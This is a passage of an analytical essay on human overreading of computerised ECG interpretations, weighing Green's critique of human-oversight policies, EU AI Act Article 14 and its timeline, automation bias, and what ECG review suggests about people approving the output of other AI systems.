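Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human review can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

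Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, because they accept bad advice and override good advice. He argues that the promise of human review still makes a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to use, and shifts the blame for its errors from the officials and companies who chose and built it to the person operating it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the people using it, though the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

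The first step is too strong for ECGs. In the Mayo comparison, confirmed reports needed major edits less than half as often as the conventional program's readings, and the physicians in Smith's study corrected far more readings than they made worse. Green himself mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare algorithm's errors.

The second step fits better. Baxter accepts some false heart attack warnings on paced tracings, according to its manual, and that choice is easier to defend because a physician is expected to review them. If a cardiologist then confirms a false warning, his name is on the error. Recording equipment can also fail to pick up a pacemaker's small pulses. A cardiologist who then misses the pacemaker is responsible for the report, although he may have had no way to see the pulses and no say in which machine the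 hospital bought.

The case for keeping the overread is that even imperfect review stops many errors. If the Mayo figures held elsewhere, abandoning it would leave about 75 more reports per 1,000 in need of major edits. A patient falsely diagnosed with atrial fibrillation would also have no particular physician to ask for a correction, and responsibility would be spread among the manufacturer, the hospital and whoever acted on the printout.

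Green doesn't want to abandon human oversight either. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned human review works, and that the public should then be able to examine and reject the plan. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, make a similar demand of medical regulators. They say that regulators endorse keeping people in the loop but concentrate on the software's accuracy, and they want more trials of how systems perform when their intended users operate them.

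For an ECG department, this would mean measuring and publishing the correction rate. That seems a better response to the evidence than dropping the overread or treating a physician's signature as proof of safety.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI. Providers must supply such a system in a way that lets its overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override its output. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

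Article 14 does not yet apply to ECG software, and an amendment in force by late July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for those. Article 14 should therefore apply to most ECG-reading neural networks in 2028. Older programs may be exempt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

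Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions can't prevent it. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. But a hospital could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with an on-screen warning and a training module without knowing how many errors its readers miss.

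### From ECGs to other kinds of AI

ECG review resembles many newer systems for overseeing AI. The machine produces a lot of output, most of it correct, and one person has to approve each item. Approval becomes routine under these conditions, so the history of ECG review is a reasonable warning for anyone designing such a system.

It can't be used to predict how often reviewers elsewhere will fail, however, partly because ECGs are unusually easy to check. Much of the evidence for a rhythm diagnosis is on the page, and an expert can reread it years later. A social worker who sees a score predicting whether a child will be removed from home within two years has nothing comparable to inspect. Some faults also can't be seen in single cases. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before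 anyone independently evaluated it. The program missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time had no good way to discover these error rates.

The older ECG software was also often worse than the specialists who reviewed it, so they had plenty to correct. Green notes that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it does better than people, then ask the same people to check it. In a trial with 50 physicians, also described in *Augmentation or erosion*, those who could use GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 76% on difficult cases. Those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who reviewed the answers of a model that outperformed them this much would probably make those answers less accurate.

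Reviewers in other fields may err in a different direction from ECG readers, who mostly let the computer's wrong statements stand. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrule an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and that this has increased the number of people in detention. A rule designed to make reviewers disagree more often could therefore do harm in a courtroom, even if it helped in a cardiology department.

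Like the Mayo ECG network, any AI that learns from what people approve can inherit the mistakes its reviewers usually miss. If the same reviewers then check its output, the remaining errors will include many of the ones they are worst at finding.
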